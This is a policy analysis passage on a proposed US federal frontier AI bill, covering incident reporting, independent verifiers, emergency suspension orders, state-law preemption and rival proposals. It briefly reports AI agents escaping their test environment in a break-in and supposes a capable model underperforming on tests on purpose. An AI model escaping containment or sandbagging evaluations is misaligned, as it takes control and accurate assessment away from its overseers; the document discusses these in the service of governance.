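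The bill also fixes the definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count even if nobody had been hurt. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in because its agents had escaped their test environment, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

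The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A company that broke a rule for 90 days could owe $90 million. State attorneys general who opted into the system could also sue for these fines, unless the US Attorney General had already done so.

In other respects the bill is weaker than SB 53. It penalises developers' false statements only in certain documents, including reports on new models, a large developer's registration, and the reports that the largest developers must file after a verifier's assessment. A false statement in a report on a new model is penalised only if the company made it knowingly. A misleading claim in a blog post could be penalised only under some other law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires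 Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The June draft had included protections for them.

The text also contradicts itself on whether the Under Secretary receives the full yearly audit. One provision gives the Under Secretary only a redacted copy, but another requires the company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which would include the audit.

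The Under Secretary's office is a weak point in the bill because so much depends on it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the only basis for the office is a single line in the bill's definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the June draft had authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's existing testing centre, which was to run the system. The July bill authorises no such sum, and its registration fees pay only for registration.

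### How a verifier would judge a safety plan

The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its framework. The largest developers would also have to hire an *independent verification organization*, or IVO, to judge whether their frameworks, management, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. This review would cover the models the developers use internally as well as those they sell. California has created a status with the same name, but it is voluntary.

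To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It could demand a company's unredacted records and interview its staff, and its report would have to disclose any important restrictions the company placed on its access. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not tone down the findings before officials saw them. The public would get a redacted version within 30 days.

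The verifier would decide whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. A simple way to write the test is:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm

A very useful model can pass the bill's test with careless safeguards. Suppose a model brings its users $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so the model easily passes. If a $10 million filter would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, it would prevent $900 million of expected harm, 90 times its cost, yet the model passes without it. American courts often judge negligence by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it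 was likely to prevent. That is a better question for a verifier too, and the Under Secretary could add it when writing the minimum requirements for assessments.

Nobody can measure the probability of such a disaster nearly this precisely, so two honest verifiers could disagree by a factor of a hundred. The formula would then make their estimates look more accurate than they are.

The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a suitable repair. But people injured in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. This immunity, which developers would not get, should bring more verifiers into the market, since few insurers would want to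 cover a firm for a billion-dollar disaster. It also means that losing the licence is almost the only penalty a careless verifier would face.

### Emergency orders and their review

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover training and internal use as well as sales. It would work in two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary view of the danger. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
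2. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs written findings of fact. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings.

A company would have ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The company could challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

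These rules would have improved the Anthropic suspension by requiring the government to give the company the preliminary basis for the order, state how Anthropic could get it lifted, and inform Congress within three days. The government might also have failed to show a catastrophic risk, because the bill sets the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53 and Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

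But the suspension lasted only 18 days, and until a final order replaces a provisional one, courts may review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. An administration could therefore keep a model off the market for six weeks without defending its evidence before a judge. In a fast-moving industry, a company could lose a large part of its lead in that time.

The bill tries to stop officials from using other laws for the same purpose. The federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. An administration that gave a different reason, such as military intelligence, might still be able to use export controls. A court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

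### One model under two drafts

Anthropic has its own draft of a federal law, which leaked in October 2026. Its thresholds for a catastrophe are $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, nearly the same as those in the FRONTIER Act. The two texts may still treat the same model differently.

A hypothetical company in the top tier is already selling its model. On 1 March its verifier reports that the safeguards are inadequate because the filter for biological weapons misses a third of disguised requests. The verifier does not call the danger imminent, because it has no evidence that anyone is planning an attack and thinks a novice would still need months of laboratory work.

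Under the FRONTIER Act, the company has until 15 March to tell the verifier what it will do. It answers that it will improve the filter in its next model, due in the autumn. The verifier must give an opinion on this plan by 22 March, and finds it inadequate. The company sends the opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted version of the original report by 31 March.

A company could keep selling a model after an unfavorable assessment. The bill fines companies for failing to hire a verifier, obstructing one or filing a misleading report, but it doesn't expressly require them to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but it might only reach the same findings. The published findings could embarrass the company and help anyone who later sued it.

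Two unclear passages might give officials more power. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the bill doesn't specify whether these rules would bind developers or only verifiers. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so the Secretary could argue that a model with a faulty filter presents such a risk today. A court might well reject that reading because it would make the word "imminent" almost redundant.

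Under Anthropic's draft, the outcome depends on whether crossing the thresholds is enough for officials to block a model. The thresholds measure how bad the harm could be, not how soon it could come. If crossing them is enough, officials could stop this model in March, provided they could show that the faulty filter might lead to 50 casualties. That reading would fit Anthropic's public position that the government should be able to block unsafe models. If officials must also show that the danger is imminent, the company keeps selling the model, as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

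If officials can act only when danger is imminent, they may act too late, particularly if the company is about to publish the weights. But a power to block any model with inadequate safeguards would let them close a business over a disputed estimate. Congress could instead let the Under Secretary order a specific repair by a specific date, with daily fines if the company missed it. The hypothetical company would then have to fix its filter in the spring, while its customers could keep using the model.

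Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added five principles for legislation on 30 November. Principles are easier to agree on than bills. For example, two laws could both follow the principle that unsafe models should not reach the public, yet lead to opposite decisions about this model if only one required officials to show that harm was imminent.

### What happens to state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. This preemption would not expire, unlike the one in the June draft. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate the people and companies that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's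 SB 315 among the laws the bill would override.

The clause protects every AI developer from these state rules, but the federal duties begin only at 10²⁶ operations. A state therefore could not require a safety framework from the developer of a smaller but dangerous model, and federal law wouldn't either. The clause covers only disclosure, audits and reports, so on its face a state could still forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's legislature tried to do before Governor Hochul had the RAISE Act amended.

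The bill's timing is also a problem. Preemption would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill, because it gives no later start date. The federal duty to publish a framework would begin a year later. Verifiers would start work up to a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, and that licensing might take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June against overriding state law before testing methods and qualified assessors exist.

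*Congress moves at tech pace* also raises a legal risk. If a court struck down the reporting duties as compelled speech, the ban on state laws could remain in force without them. A sentence making the ban depend on the federal duties would prevent this.

Companies want one national rulebook. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, few of which deal with frontier models. The cost argument is weak for frontier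 models because the three state laws on them are already very similar and exempt small companies from most requirements.

State legislators answer that they acted while Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, proposed a bill much like SB 53, and the White House called his bill "unfixable". It passed a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes broad preemption. He criticises even a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

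On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Companies would have to disclose and audit their work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

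A federal floor answers the main objection, but someone must decide which law is stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is plainly weaker than the federal 72 hours. Illinois's audit is harder to classify because it would cover a company that the federal bill would not, one with revenue of $600 million a year that had spent $900 million on AI in three years. But the federal bill has daily fines and gives the auditor access to staff and systems. Courts might have to choose between the two audits if they compared whole laws, whereas the Illinois audit could still apply to that company if they compared one provision at a time. The final text should specify which comparison applies.

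Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Few states would then need to add anything, so companies would have little reason to fear a patchwork of state laws.

### Government review, self-regulation, charters and a ban

Other proposals would put the decision about a model in different hands.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would make government review of frontier models mandatory. Trump's June order lets companies choose whether to show the government a powerful model before release, so a company with something to hide can decline. The effect of a mandatory review would depend on what officials could do afterwards. If a company needed their permission to release the model, the review would amount to licensing. If they could only send the company their concerns, they would have less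 influence than a verifier who published a bad report.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act also concerns testing before release, but its incident reporting would be voluntary. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes it as one of several bills that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. A requirement that a model can be shut down is useful in an emergency, but Congress would still have to decide who may order the shutdown and on what evidence.

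Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Lau and colleagues cite a July Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering something similar. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the brokerage firms it regulates. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Most brokerages that deal with the public must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals.

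An AI version of FINRA could pay engineers more than the government does and update its tests quickly. Companies also could not shop for a lenient regulator, as they could with verifiers. However, the few companies that build frontier models would be paying for their own regulator, whereas FINRA has thousands of member firms and depends little on any one of them.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposes federal charters. American companies normally get their charters from a state, often Delaware, which asks very little about what they do. A federal charter could make a company's right to operate depend on federal conditions, such as safety duties or rules for its directors. These conditions would cover the whole company, including models it never released. But revoking a charter would be so severe that officials might hesitate to do it over one faulty filter, so a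 charter law would also need smaller penalties.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Under a ban, Congress would decide in advance, and nobody would weigh a particular model's benefits against its risks. Supporters can argue that a mistake with such a system could be irreversible, so no verifier's estimate would be good enough.

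A ban on superintelligent models would be hard to apply because officials would need a way to identify such a model before it was finished. A computation threshold would forbid some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that needed less computation. A threshold based on abilities might not detect the danger until the model existed, and a capable model might do badly on the tests on purpose. American law alone also could not stop a foreign developer. A ban may still be justified, but it would need much the same inspectors and access as the FRONTIER Act.

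Congress could combine any of these designs with a floor, with full preemption, or with no preemption at all.

### Capture, delay and weak self-regulation

Critics of regulation fear that large companies will use it to keep out smaller ones. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by applying its most expensive duty only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so an established company would bear costs that a new competitor would not.

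Verifiers are more vulnerable to capture. Only a few companies would be in the top tier, and each would choose and pay its own verifier. A firm with two clients could not easily afford to lose one. The bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on their independence. It would be better for the Under Secretary to assign verifiers and collect their fees from the companies, much as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

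It is also fair to be suspicious of a law that Anthropic drafted and would have to obey, because a company prefers rules it already follows. But the regulated company also knows where the dangers are, and legislators can adopt a good clause without trusting its author. They should look hardest at the parts that would place no burden on Anthropic.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would not need approval before a release. It could publish its report on the day of the launch, and the verifier would follow its own schedule. It is therefore unfair to compare the Act to the "DMV for AI" that David Sacks has attacked. The Department of Motor Vehicles is the state office that issues driving licences, and it is notorious for its queues.

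The objection is stronger against a review that must end before a model goes on sale. Downloadable models may trail closed ones by three to six months, so a 30-day review would use up between a sixth and a third of a developer's lead. It could also delay security tools that defenders need. Supporters can reply that finding a serious danger is worth a month's delay, and that officials could test an unfinished model while the company completed it. A firm deadline would help, because if officials missed it, the company could go ahead unless they issued an emergency order.

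Sacks's complaint also overlooks the delays that come from having no procedure, such as Anthropic's in June.

Self-regulation raises the opposite worry, that the regulator will be too weak. FINRA's authority comes largely from the SEC. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body exercising government power may need government supervision. Without a government agency behind it, an AI self-regulatory body might only be able to expel members, which could then keep operating outside it.

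An agency can fail too. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud for years while the SEC and the brokerage industry's own regulators examined his firm, and the SEC had received detailed warnings. But an agency adds the power to compel evidence and a duty to answer to Congress. The FRONTIER Act provides some of this on paper, but an Under Secretary without money or technical staff would have to accept whatever the verifiers reported.

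### Open-weight developers under each proposal

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. As under SB 53, a developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when it released the weights. Releasing the weights of a model it had already sold access to would usually count as a "substantial modification" and require a new report. A verifier assessing one of the largest developers would also have to consider that users could remove the model's safeguards.

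Emergency orders would work poorly once a model's weights were published. An order would automatically cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and acted together with them. That might include a hosting site that kept distributing the weights with the developer, but not a stranger who had already downloaded a copy. The Secretary would therefore need to act before the release, when it might be hardest to show that the danger was imminent.

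Anthropic's thresholds are based on harm and are the same for open and closed models. In practice, any test based on possible harm is harder for an open model to pass, because its developer cannot rely on monitoring or suspending accounts. This is reasonable if the test is accurate, but a test that exaggerated the danger of competing models would give Anthropic a commercial advantage.

A strict kill-switch law would be hardest on open developers. Nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so the law would effectively prohibit publishing any model it covered. Mandatory review would suit open models better if it happened before the weights were released. A self-regulatory body or a federal charter would have little power over a developer based in China whose weights Americans could download. A ban on superintelligence would make no sense if it exempted open models, because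 they would be the hardest to recall.

### Prospects after the midterm elections

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January has to start again.

Democrats won control of both chambers in November. They will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

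Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Losing him would make Republican votes harder to find. Under the original bill, companies would have accepted federal duties in exchange for escaping state ones. Floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws survive, gives them much less. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so Trump has an obvious reason to veto such a bill.

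Congress is also under pressure to pass AI legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The law firm sees bipartisan support for compulsory safety frameworks but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills.

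The sponsors could probably win more votes by dropping the provisions that companies dislike most, such as the verifiers. The votes would not be worth the loss, because California and New York already require companies to publish frameworks but have no one to judge them. Compromising on preemption would weaken the bill less. For instance, Congress could override state rules on incident reports, where one fast national system is clearly better than several, and leave the states free to require stricter audits.
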